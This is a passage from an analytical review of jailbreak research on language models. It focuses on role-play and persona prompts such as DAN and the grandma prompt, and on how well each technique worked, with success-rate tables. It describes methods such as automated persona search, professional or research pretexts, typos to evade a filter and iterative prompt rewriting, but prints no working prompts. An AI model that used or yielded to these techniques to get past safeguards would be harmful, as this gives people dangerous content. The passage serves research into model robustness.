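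Almost all the jailbreaks that early users shared used role-play. Only two did not, which leaves too few for comparison to tell much about how much role-play contributed. One of the two disguised the question as a programming exercise, and the other asked for a developer mode.

The success rates by type of prompt are only slightly more informative. Prompts with a character succeeded in 87% of attempts. Prompts that invoked a more powerful model, or asked ChatGPT to simulate being jailbroken, succeeded in about 93%, though most of these also involved pretending. The three prompts that asked ChatGPT to continue a text, which are the closest in form to giving a model an extremist's manifesto to continue, succeeded in 80%. The gap may mean nothing, since there were only three such prompts and the categories overlap, but there is no sign here that supplying text to continue worked better than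 giving instructions.

Jailbreak prompts raised the rate at which GPT-4 gave forbidden answers from 29% of attempts to 74.6%. Without the two topics that ChatGPT never refused, the rate rose from 5% to 66%. GPT-3.5, the older model, gave forbidden answers in 87.2% of attempts with a jailbreak (Liu and colleagues attribute this figure to GPT-4 in their text, but their tables show that it belongs to GPT-3.5).

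### The larger collection

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, three websites and two public datasets, all shared by users between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks because users had marked them as such. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted exactly one. A core of 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 on Discord over 250 days. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites overtook Reddit and Discord as the main source of jailbreaks.

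Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, which they call communities. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average, measured by how long people kept posting the prompts, whether or not they still worked. The eleven larger families lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The original DAN family lasted from January to October 2023.

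The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or word fragments), 50% longer than ordinary prompts. But when Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. This is a problem for the idea that role-play is evidence of a harmful author, since thousands of harmless players write similar text. A few phrases about ignoring the rules could still be strong evidence, though, and a map of general meaning might not reflect them.

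### What the prompts changed

To test the jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policies restricted. They picked five prompts from each of the eleven larger families and asked every question five times with each prompt, making 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the answer actually addressed the question. (How much real harm such answers could do is a separate matter.)

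They tried this on six models. The most instructive comparison is between OpenAI's models and Dolly, a small open model from Databricks. Databricks had trained Dolly to follow instructions but, unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, had not trained it on human ratings of its answers.

| Model and questions | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
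| GPT-4, all topics | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| Dolly, all topics | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3.5, illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4, illegal activity | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Dolly, illegal activity | 77.3% | 77.2% | 89.3% |

Five prompts scored above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. The high rates without a jailbreak come mostly from topics like political lobbying and legal opinions, where the models rarely refused.

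Dolly answered 77% of questions about illegal activity without being given a persona. On average, the jailbreaks didn't change that rate, while they raised GPT-3.5's about tenfold. This is roughly what we would expect if the prompts mainly overcome a trained tendency to refuse. If they worked by evoking authors more willing to discuss crime, they should have raised Dolly's rate too, since it had some room to rise. However, Dolly was a weak model, and some of its failures may have been muddled answers that no persona could have fixed.

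Shen and colleagues also ran the answers through software that detects abusive language. It rated more than 22% of the answers as toxic for a family of prompts that demanded profanity in every sentence, but only 0.01% for the original DAN family. So the original DAN prompts got ChatGPT to answer forbidden questions with almost no abusive language. This is what one would expect if the Assistant were answering under another name, though a real harmful author might also be polite.

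On political lobbying, however, GPT-3.5 answered fewer questions with a jailbreak (89.6%) than without one (96.7%). In one case, a jailbreak had given ChatGPT a character devised for sexual role-play, and the character declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose. The character made ChatGPT less compliant in this case, which fits the amplification argument's prediction that a character's limits should show up in the answers.

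Longer prompts did not work noticeably better. Across the 55 prompts, the correlation between length and success was 0.16, which could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that users succeeded by adding text, but it does not fairly test whether more evidence about an author helps, because much of the extra length was rules.

### What the updates did

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% for the March 2023 version and 67.1% for the June version, then fell to 10.3% for the November version. By November, the best prompt's success rate had fallen from 99.8% to 47.7%.

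Without a jailbreak, ChatGPT still answered about 41% of the questions in all three versions, so it had not become more cautious in general. The November version also refused some of the jailbreak prompts even when the question was a simple sum. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. If so, the drop shows that OpenAI could recognise DAN prompts, but not how much weight the model gave to harmful authors.

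The safeguard was also fairly easy to evade. Adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best success rate back to 85.7%. A misspelled prompt still describes the same character and gives the same instructions, so this result fits either explanation of why DAN worked.

### What the collections miss

Both collections contain only prompts that somebody thought worth posting. A user who tried ten ideas, got ten refusals and gave up does not appear in either. The 1,405 jailbreaks could have come from 5,000 attempts or five million, and the success rates would look the same. Some Discord users also asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, so the collections probably miss some successes too.

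The collections matter for the amplification argument, which holds that a user can search for a prompt that works. They show that somebody found one and that everyone else could then copy it, which is good evidence that a rare success could become common with the models of 2023. They do not show how long the search took, which researchers can learn only by watching people try. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 participants of varied expertise as they wrote jailbreak prompts.

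Popular prompts also didn't work much better than obscure ones. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the small, short-lived families and found an average success rate of 64.4% on GPT-3.5, compared with 68.5% for the famous ones. DAN may be famous partly because it came early and has a memorable name.

### The grandma prompt

The grandma prompt is much less well documented. In April 2023, a Discord user asked the chatbot Clyde, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to play a grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory and used to talk about the work at bedtime. Clyde replied with an affectionate monologue that included instructions for making napalm. Screenshots spread on social media, news sites reported on them, and users tried the same idea on ChatGPT with other requests.

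No published study seems to have measured how often the grandma prompt works. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a separate figure for it. Zeng and colleagues class it as an emotional appeal, so the nearest category in later tests is persuasion. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the five most successful persuasion techniques on recent models in *LJ-Bench*, but emotional appeals were not among them. Screenshots don't show the success rate either, because people rarely post refusals.

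The grandma prompt has no obvious rare harmful author. A fond grandmother is neither rare nor harmful, and the details about bereavement and bedtime make a malicious writer less likely. Her job is the only detail that suggests dangerous knowledge.

A defender of the amplification argument could reply that the author need not be malicious. The prompt might pick out someone who knows a dangerous procedure and has an innocent reason to describe it, such as a retired factory worker reminiscing to her family. This amendment is sensible and makes the argument more general, because the user needs a writer who will share the information, whatever the motive.

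But it has trouble explaining the content. Real grandmothers who worked in factories do not recite complete procedures to sleepy children, so a faithful imitation of one would be mostly atmosphere, with few exact quantities. If Clyde's instructions were accurate, the model presumably got them from technical writing, and the grandmother persona provided only the voice and an excuse for answering.

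### DAN on newer models

The 2023 collections describe chatbots that companies have since replaced. Tseng and colleagues tested later chatbots with 630 questions about 76 kinds of crime, which they based mainly on California law. A grader model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or useless reply) to 5 (detailed, specific help).

Three of their attacks are useful to compare: a DAN prompt, a request for help researching a television crime series, and a prompt that gave the model no character and told it to forget its moral restrictions. The DAN and television prompts they print also tell the model not to use the usual wording of refusals, and by their description the third did too.

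| Model | No jailbreak | DAN | Television research | No character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| o3-mini | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

DAN had almost no effect on OpenAI's newer models. The television pretext did considerably better on GPT-4o, perhaps because it is less well known. GPT-3.5's score of 4.1 is surprising given the safeguard of November 2023, but Tseng and colleagues used their own wording, and small changes had gotten past that safeguard before.

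The last column shows no consistent benefit from including a character in the prompt. Telling the model to forget its morals worked slightly better than DAN on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and far better on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, resisted the bare instruction but often complied with DAN. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the character, but the results suggest that no single explanation of DAN will fit every model.

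DAN's decline is also a slight problem for the amplification argument. He was new in January 2023, but the training data for later models presumably includes many DAN prompts, DAN conversations and articles about DAN, so he should now be easier to imitate than ever. But he mostly fails on newer models, which suggests that the companies' post-training matters more than the character's familiarity. This is unsurprising, since anyone training a model to resist jailbreaks would start with a character this famous.

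The models in the table date from early 2025 or before. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an automated test of three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with roughly 50,000 attempts on each. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five grader models agreed. Fixed templates, which included role-play, ciphers and other disguises, succeeded 0.2% of the time or less. The study gives no separate figure for DAN prompts, which are templates of this kind.

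Searching for a prompt still worked better than reusing one. The most effective attack in the same study, in which a program keeps rewriting the prompt in response to refusals, succeeded for 5.0% to 8.8% of the harmful requests. With the same kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues got average scores of 4.5 or more out of 5 from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, all of which had resisted DAN. The decline of DAN means that users of the latest models can no longer count on copying a working prompt from Reddit, but it doesn't refute the claim that they can find one.

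Small open models remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and further training can make them more so even when the training material is harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on mathematics problems, legal reasoning and similar tasks, then tried five standard jailbreaks, including DAN and a role-play prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five jailbreaks averaged a success rate between 7% and 12%, depending on the training method and material. With the most common methods, DAN worked better the longer the model had trained on mathematics.

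Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models questions that test for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Long training by the ordinary method pushed the answers towards these traits. A method that penalises departures from the original model prevented this drift, yet on the mathematics data it had an average jailbreak rate of 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary method. This is weak evidence against the idea that DAN and its relatives work by drawing on nasty characters, since in that case models that had drifted towards these traits might be easier to jailbreak. The evidence is weak because the averages combine five different attacks with short and long training, and the drift appeared only after long training.

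### Role-play in real misuse

Most people who shared DAN prompts seem to have been curious or bored, and a successful jailbreak in a laboratory harms nobody. The few documented cases of serious misuse look rather different from DAN.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which attackers used its model Claude. They posed as employees of security firms and presented the work as defensive testing. Anthropic called this role-play, but the attackers, not Claude, took on the false identity. The deception required Claude to treat them as honest professionals rather than adopt a criminal persona itself.

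In the mixture model, the pretext should lower the weight of harmful authors because it is evidence of a harmless setting. This is nearly the reverse of the amplification argument. The harm then comes from the ordinary part of the model, which helps security staff with tasks that would be crimes for anyone else.

A small experiment suggests that such pretexts still worked in 2026. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested three models in five conversations each, with another model as the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 complied twice, once after a claim that the request was for graduate research and once after a story about testing a network. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied once, also after the research claim, and GPT-5.2 complied once. The successful pretexts against Claude and Gemini were all about the user's purpose. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models.

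An August 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that a teenager got past ChatGPT's safety responses about self-harm by saying his questions were for a story. OpenAI disputes that it was responsible. If the allegation is accurate, the fiction was again a reason for asking, and ChatGPT did not have to play a villain.

Neither case gives a success rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people have tried the same pretexts and been refused, or how many have succeeded without anyone noticing.

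## Experiments with automated persona modulation

The experiment Shah and colleagues published in November 2023 is the closest match to the amplification argument, because each prompt names a type of person who might supply the harmful content.

### How the attack worked

Shah and colleagues listed 43 categories of harm that AI companies prohibit, from xenophobia to tax evasion. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one test question, invented five characters who would go along with it, and wrote three prompts for each character. The researchers ran every prompt three times, which gave 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. For comparison, they asked each question 20 times without a persona, which gave 860 answers per model.

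The researchers had to write only one jailbreak by hand, which got GPT-4 to act as their assistant. After that, each category took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. GPT-3.5 generally failed in the same role.

The prompts were tested on GPT-4 itself and then, unchanged, on Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B. The last two columns of this table give the results as odds.

| Model | Harmful answers, no persona | Harmful answers, persona | Increase in odds | Increase in nats |
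|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | about 320-fold | 5.8 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | about 110-fold | 4.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | about 240-fold | 5.5 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its tables agree on these figures.)

### Why 5.8 nats is not an author's weight

Persona prompts raised GPT-4's odds of giving a harmful answer from about 1:430 to about 3:4. At five nats per sentence, as in the earlier worked example, slightly more than one sentence would account for the change. The corresponding probabilities, 0.23% and 42%, are not necessarily the prior and posterior weights of harmful authors in GPT-4.

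The mixture model does not support this conclusion, because the ordinary part of the model can also give harmful answers. A persona prompt could raise the rate to 42%, and so produce the same table, while leaving the harmful authors' weight near zero, for example by getting the ordinary Assistant to play a role.

The 42% also pools 215 different characters. GPT-4 always gave harmful answers in the cult behaviour category and never did in the extortion category, so no single author's weight went from 0.23% to 42%. The 0.23% is also uncertain, because it comes from two harmful answers out of 860. The odds would have increased about 630-fold with one harmful answer and about 210-fold with three.

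### Questions with nothing to refuse

Most jailbreak studies request something plainly forbidden and count how often the model complies. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions, and its safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones, so many were innocent. The question for sexism was about the roles of men and women in society, and the one for academic cheating was about how to get ahead in one's studies quickly. The question for genocide was about population control, which Shah and colleagues admit is not strictly the same subject.

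A chatbot can answer all of these fully and harmlessly, so the baseline was low partly because the models had little to refuse. It is therefore weak evidence of how far post-training had suppressed harmful authors. The study did not include explicit questions without a persona, which it would have needed to measure refusal.

This makes the 185-fold increase less impressive as a jailbreak, but it supports the argument's first prediction, that the harm should follow the character. With DAN, the user's question already specifies the harm. If a model answers a neutral question about men and women with a sexist tirade, the sexism must have come from the persona prompt. It is unclear which part of the prompt produced it. Shah and colleagues withheld their prompts for safety reasons, so readers can't tell how much of the text described the character and how much told the model to stay in the role.

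GPT-4 also graded the answers, deciding whether each one contained any harmful content related to the category. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand and found that 91% of those GPT-4 had flagged were harmful, but that it had missed about a third of the harmful ones. If the same error rates applied to the answers GPT-4 gave in character, the true rate of harmful answers would be nearer 59% than 42%.

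Shah and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound. But the same check implies that the grader wrongly flagged about 8 of 180 harmless answers, or 4%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 38 of GPT-4's 860 answers without a persona, but it flagged only two. Its false positives were probably mostly answers given in character, where it could mistake a menacing tone for harm.

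### Opinions and crimes

The success rates varied enormously between categories. These are some of them, with each model's figure based on 45 answers:

| Category | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-33B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 100% | 98% | 91% | 96% |
| Disinformation campaigns | 87% | 78% | 84% | 83% |
| Sexism | 100% | 82% | 60% | 81% |
| Insider trading | 71% | 58% | 84% | 71% |
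| Tax evasion | 53% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Illegal hacking | 49% | 13% | 7% | 23% |
| Identity theft | 33% | 4% | 16% | 18% |
| Malware | 9% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Theft | 9% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Seven categories of prejudice averaged 74%, while nine categories of specific crime averaged 31%. Among the crimes, insider trading, tax evasion and human trafficking were all above 60%, and hacking, identity theft, extortion, doxing (publishing someone's private details), malware and theft were all below 25%.

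A prejudiced answer needs only an attitude, and one bigoted sentence is enough for the grader to count it as harmful. Help with malware also needs technical knowledge. GPT-4 presumably matched personas to hacking as well as it matched them to xenophobia. If a persona supplied the character's knowledge along with his attitude, the hacker personas should have worked about as well as the xenophobic ones, but they worked far worse.

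Other explanations are possible. Developers may have trained the models harder against computer crime than against bigotry. The result for each category also depends on a single question, and some neutral questions gave the character a much better opening than others. A sexist character can easily express sexism when asked about men and women, but a hacker character may not describe a crime when asked a neutral question about computers.

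The character was not the only influence, since the models often reacted very differently to the same prompts. In the terrorism category, Claude 2 gave harmful answers 73% of the time and the other two models 9%. Vicuna was the least vulnerable overall despite being the smallest of the three, perhaps because it was worse at playing characters.

A person could improve the attack by adjusting GPT-4's prompts and continuing the conversation. Shah and colleagues estimate that this took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for writing everything by hand. They report harmful answers to almost all the questions, but give only selected examples, including drug synthesis, and no success rate.

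### Assigning an identity by name

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues described a simpler test they had run that March. They told ChatGPT to imitate the style of one of 90 identities, most of them public figures, and asked it for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. Perspective, an automated tool, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness or hostility. They ran each request five times and kept the highest score. They also measured how often ChatGPT answered when they asked it for something toxic.

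| Identity | Toxicity | Toxic requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Democratic politicians | 0.18 | 59% |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |

Deshpande and colleagues' study is better evidence that harmful output depends on the character than anything in Shah and colleagues' study, because its prompts differed only in the identity. Changing "good" to "bad" raised the toxicity tenfold. Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be a bad person, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of ChatGPT's imitations.

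ChatGPT was barely more toxic as a businessperson than with no identity, yet it answered four times as many of the toxic requests (last column). So giving it almost any identity seems to have weakened its refusals, while the particular identity affected how toxic the answers were.

The amplification argument is less able to explain the result for "a bad person", a persona that was considerably more toxic than the dictators. Dictators left speeches and books for a model to learn from, but nobody writes under the name "a bad person", so the phrase does not pick out an author in the training text. It works more like an instruction to be nasty, which a model could follow by drawing on everything it has read about nastiness, including novels, news reports and complaints about other people.

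*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese with four newer models, 240 social groups and more than 1.4 million answers. Unpleasant personas again tended to raise toxicity, but by very different amounts. When the researchers asked for something toxic, a "hateful" persona multiplied the typical toxicity score by 9.4 on Qwen. On Hunyuan, which refused most often, scores with unpleasant personas were typically 1 to 1.3 times the baseline.

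Ernie's toxicity score rose more than 40-fold with a "dreadful" persona, even when the researchers had asked it to say something good. The increase is this large mainly because Ernie's normal toxicity was close to zero. Still, the request was friendly, so the hostility can only have come from the persona. Hunyuan's results suggest that a developer can suppress most of this effect, at least if it accepts many refusals.

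### Invented villains and real ones

Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, explain persona jailbreaks by a bias in the training text. Writers on a given topic tend to share a style. Scientific papers rarely contain slang, for example, and people who write harmful instructions rarely present them as ethical. On this account, a model learns to associate styles with content, so a user who gets it to write in a criminal's style will also get the criminal's content. This is a more specific version of the amplification argument's second step. Collu and colleagues did not check their explanation against any training text.

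The researchers tested characters with and without a description. They took 40 explicit questions from Shen and colleagues' collection, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud, and had the chatbots devise a villain for each subject. In one test, they gave the model only the villain's name.

GPT-3.5 gave dangerous information for one of the 40 questions with no persona, and for five when given the deliberately neutral name "James Smith". With the most effective villain's name, it did so for 27, though ten of those answers came with a disclaimer or a warning. Since each villain's speciality covered only ten questions, at least 17 of the 27 answers were outside it. This is weak evidence against the prediction that a character should be useful only for his own kind of harm, because a bare name suggests a villain without specifying his speciality.

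Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, answered none of the questions without a persona and 14 as James Smith, so even a neutral persona weakened its refusals. When given the propagandist's name, which included the title "Doctor", Gemini answered 28 questions but GPT-3.5 answered only four. Collu and colleagues suspect that the title made the character seem trustworthy. If so, it is unclear why the title did not have the same effect on Gemini.

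They then had the model write a long biography of each villain, fed the biography into a new conversation, and asked the villain about his own subject. GPT-3.5 gave dangerous information for 38 of the 40 questions and Gemini for all 40. This fits the prediction that a fuller portrait works better than a name, although the biographies also made the prompts longer and spread them over several turns. An automated version later succeeded on 39 questions with GPT-4o-mini and all 40 with GPT-4.1-mini. These last figures are less dramatic than they look, because a question counted as a success if any one of up to 20 attempts worked.

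In informal tests by Collu and colleagues, asking the models to be Adolf Hitler or Pablo Escobar did not get past their safeguards. This is hard to fit with a simple version of the amplification argument. If a persona prompt worked by pointing to an author in the training text, famous criminals should work best, because so much text exists by or about them. Developers may have trained their models specifically to resist prompts that use these names. Deshpande and colleagues did get hostile remarks from models playing dictators, but they were asking for insults, not the instructions that Collu and colleagues wanted.

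Hate speech was also the most resistant subject in Collu and colleagues' tests, while prejudice was among the easiest in Shah and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that Collu and colleagues' questions openly asked for hatred of particular groups, which the models could recognise and refuse, while Shah and colleagues' questions did not. If this is right, the 96% for xenophobia shows that the models would express a xenophobe's views when nothing in the question revealed its harmful purpose, not that post-training had failed to cover xenophobia.

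Collu and colleagues also tried to reproduce Shah and colleagues' attack but could not, because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the attack still works on three open models, which gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of such prompts.

### When a program chooses the persona

In all these studies, the researchers or their chatbots chose the characters in advance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search instead in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*. They started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, leaving out names and backgrounds. A program repeatedly blended and reworded the descriptions, tested them on 200 harmful requests, and kept the ones that led to the fewest refusals.

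After 40 rounds of the search, the best personas for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were playful and whimsical rather than criminal. On GPT-4o-mini, 29 of the 35 surviving descriptions specified short sentences, up from one at the start, and 23 specified self-mocking humour, up from three.

With the winning persona, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on a standard set of 520 harmful requests fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but its harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. In the published examples, the model deflects the request with a joke and proposes something wholesome instead. The software counted only explicit refusals, so it missed these. The persona had changed the tone in which the model declined, and a study that relied on this count alone would have reported an almost perfect jailbreak.

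Zhang and colleagues then ran the search again on GPT-4o-mini, this time keeping the personas that produced the most harmful answers. The winning persona was a charming schemer who wants power. They compared it with the winner of the first search on a second set of requests, with and without rewording the requests to be more persuasive.

| Persona | Explicit refusals | Harmful answers | Harmful answers with persuasion |
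|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 22.5% | 44.1% |
| Joker, selected for fewest refusals | 3.4% | 28.8% | 53.3% |
| Schemer, selected for most harm | 23.7% | 45.1% | 43.7% |

The schemer is good evidence for the first prediction. The search began with a mixed group of fictional characters, and rewarding harm led it to a harmful type that nobody had specified. However, this was a single search on one model, and it doubled the rate of harmful answers, whereas Shah and colleagues reported a 185-fold increase. The difference is partly due to the much higher starting rate, since GPT-4o-mini sometimes answered these requests even though they were openly harmful.

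The joker persona is evidence for a different mechanism. It added little harm by itself but made persuasion more effective, while the schemer did not. A joker doesn't suggest a writer who knows how to commit crimes. The persona seems to have made refusal less likely, leaving the persuasive wording to elicit the content. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined on Llama 3.1 8B, the persona shifted the model's attention from the sensitive words in the request to the words about style. This fits the explanation, but one example can't establish it.

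Personas with no harmful associations can have large effects when combined with other attacks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models descriptions of ordinary personalities, such as an agreeable or a conscientious person. The descriptions alone never produced a harmful answer. Park and colleagues then added jailbreaks they had prepared for the same models without any personality description.

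A conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. It raised the rate of a second attack by only four points and did not change that of a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, all five personalities lowered the first attack's success rate. Everyday roles also had an effect. On a model where the attack normally succeeded 14% of the time, the role of philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 points and the role of performance engineer lowered it by ten.

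Wording alone did not explain these effects. When Park and colleagues reworded each personality ten times for one model and one attack, the five personalities kept the same order on average, and personality accounted for about three quarters of the variation. So the model was responding to the character, but not to how harmful the character was, since conscientious people are unlikely to be criminals. A researcher who tested only villains on Llama 2 7B could easily have seen a similar jump and attributed it to villainy.

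### How far the harm follows the character

The results strongly support the first prediction for tone and opinion. Bad personas produce more abuse than good ones, a xenophobic persona gives xenophobic answers to neutral questions, and searching for personas that elicit harmful output turns up a schemer. But an actor playing these characters would also match their tone and opinions, so the results don't show that the model is writing as a rare harmful author. A better test is whether the model also takes on the character's particular skills and limits.

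*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how faithfully leading models play villains. The models were given detailed profiles and scenes for 800 fictional characters, divided equally between moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Other models graded how well each performance matched the character's listed traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for the paragons to 3.14 for the flawed but good characters, 2.71 for the egoists and 2.62 for the villains.

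The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. Tools like Perspective detect crude aggression, but they would score a faithful imitation of a swindler close to zero because it would be polite. The large increases in toxicity found in the toxicity studies may therefore partly reflect how models caricature bad people, and a better imitation could be more dangerous even though it scored as less toxic.

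Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the weak villains. Scarcity is another possible explanation, since villains made up only 2.6% of the nearly 55,000 portrayals in the collection they used. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) bears on both explanations. It trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the villains' share from zero to half. The model became better at role-play, but at the expense of its safety scores. More examples of villains evidently help a model to play them.

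The strongest test of the first prediction would swap the characters, so that a propagandist answered the questions about malware and a hacker answered the ones about sexism, with prompts of the same length and the same instructions to stay in the role. If the character determines which kind of harmful answer the model gives, both attacks should fail after the swap. Shah and colleagues asked their characters only about the category for which GPT-4 had invented them, and Collu and colleagues tested their full biographies only on questions that suited them. Their high success rates therefore don't show whether the match between character and question made a difference.

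## Whether the persona itself does the work

If persona jailbreaks work by making a harmful author likely, removing only the character from the prompt should make most of them fail.

### Taking a role-play prompt apart

Chowdhury and colleagues ran this test on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote four role-play wrappers for them. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the unwrapped requests, depending on the model and the collection, but only between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the four wrappers.

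In this first comparison, the plain prompts began with a system message (a standing instruction from the developer) telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The wrapped prompts left it out, which could explain some of the fall in refusals. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its two conditions differed only in the wrapper, which reduced its refusals from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

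In the main experiment, the system message was the same throughout. Chowdhury and colleagues cut each wrapper into its persona, its scenario and its closing instructions, and tried all eight combinations on 457 requests. They did not change the wording or order of the parts they kept. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Parts of the wrapper | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
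| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

(The remaining answers neither refused nor gave harmful help.)

The persona alone had very little effect. Removing it from the complete wrapper lowered the rate of harmful answers from 80.2% to 65.8%, so the prompt kept about four fifths of its effectiveness. Removing the scenario or the instructions lowered the rate about twice as much. This is roughly what we would expect if the Assistant is answering under another name, and it counts against the prediction that removing the character would greatly weaken the prompt.

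With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised them by only 12.4 points, but this understates the persona's effect because the prompt already worked most of the time without it. In the three-model results, the persona added 31.2 points to the scenario alone and 24.5 to the instructions alone.

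A fairer comparison averages each part's contribution over the six orders in which the parts could be added. By that calculation, the persona contributes the least, accounting for about 15 of the 66 points between the bare request and the complete wrapper. The scenario accounts for 24 and the instructions for 27.

The parts also reinforced one another more than independent pieces of evidence would. Used alone, the persona, scenario and instructions raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 nats. If those amounts added up, as they did in the earlier worked example, the complete wrapper would have produced harmful answers about 41% of the time instead of 80%. Averaging over different models and requests distorts sums like this, so the gap is only suggestive. But it makes sense if the three parts read as a coherent assignment only when combined.

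The instructions seem to do more than prevent refusals. Refusal rates were almost identical whether the scenario was combined with the persona or with the instructions, but the rate of harmful answers was 15 points higher with the instructions. Without the instructions, about a quarter of the answers neither refused nor helped.

The persona's effect is also the least certain of the three. Other models graded the answers and marked about one in six as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far each effect could shift if the uncertain and in-between grades were wrong. Even in the worst case, the scenario and the instructions would have raised the rate of harmful answers, but the persona's effect could have been anywhere from a fall of 26.5 points to a rise of 46.3. Errors that extreme are unlikely, but no independent human check of the grades rules out smaller ones.

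### Professionals instead of villains

The four characters were a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, an operator in a security exercise and a historian of security breaches. None was a criminal. The persona part of each wrapper also described the character's assignment, so even this experiment did not completely isolate the effect of the character.

A defender of the amplification argument can fairly object that Chowdhury and colleagues never tested a harmful author. A character chosen to suit the harmful request, like those in Shah and colleagues' study, might contribute much more than 15 points, but these results don't show how much. Repeating the experiment with a villain in place of the analyst would settle this.

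The wrappers got harmful answers to most requests by naming respectable professionals. The only wrongdoer was an adversary the professional was studying, or imitating for an exercise. In the mixture model, an intelligence briefing is evidence that the author is an intelligence officer, so it should lower the weight of criminal authors or leave it unchanged. The harmful answers presumably came from the ordinary part of the model, which produces reports about dangerous subjects because many ordinary people write them.

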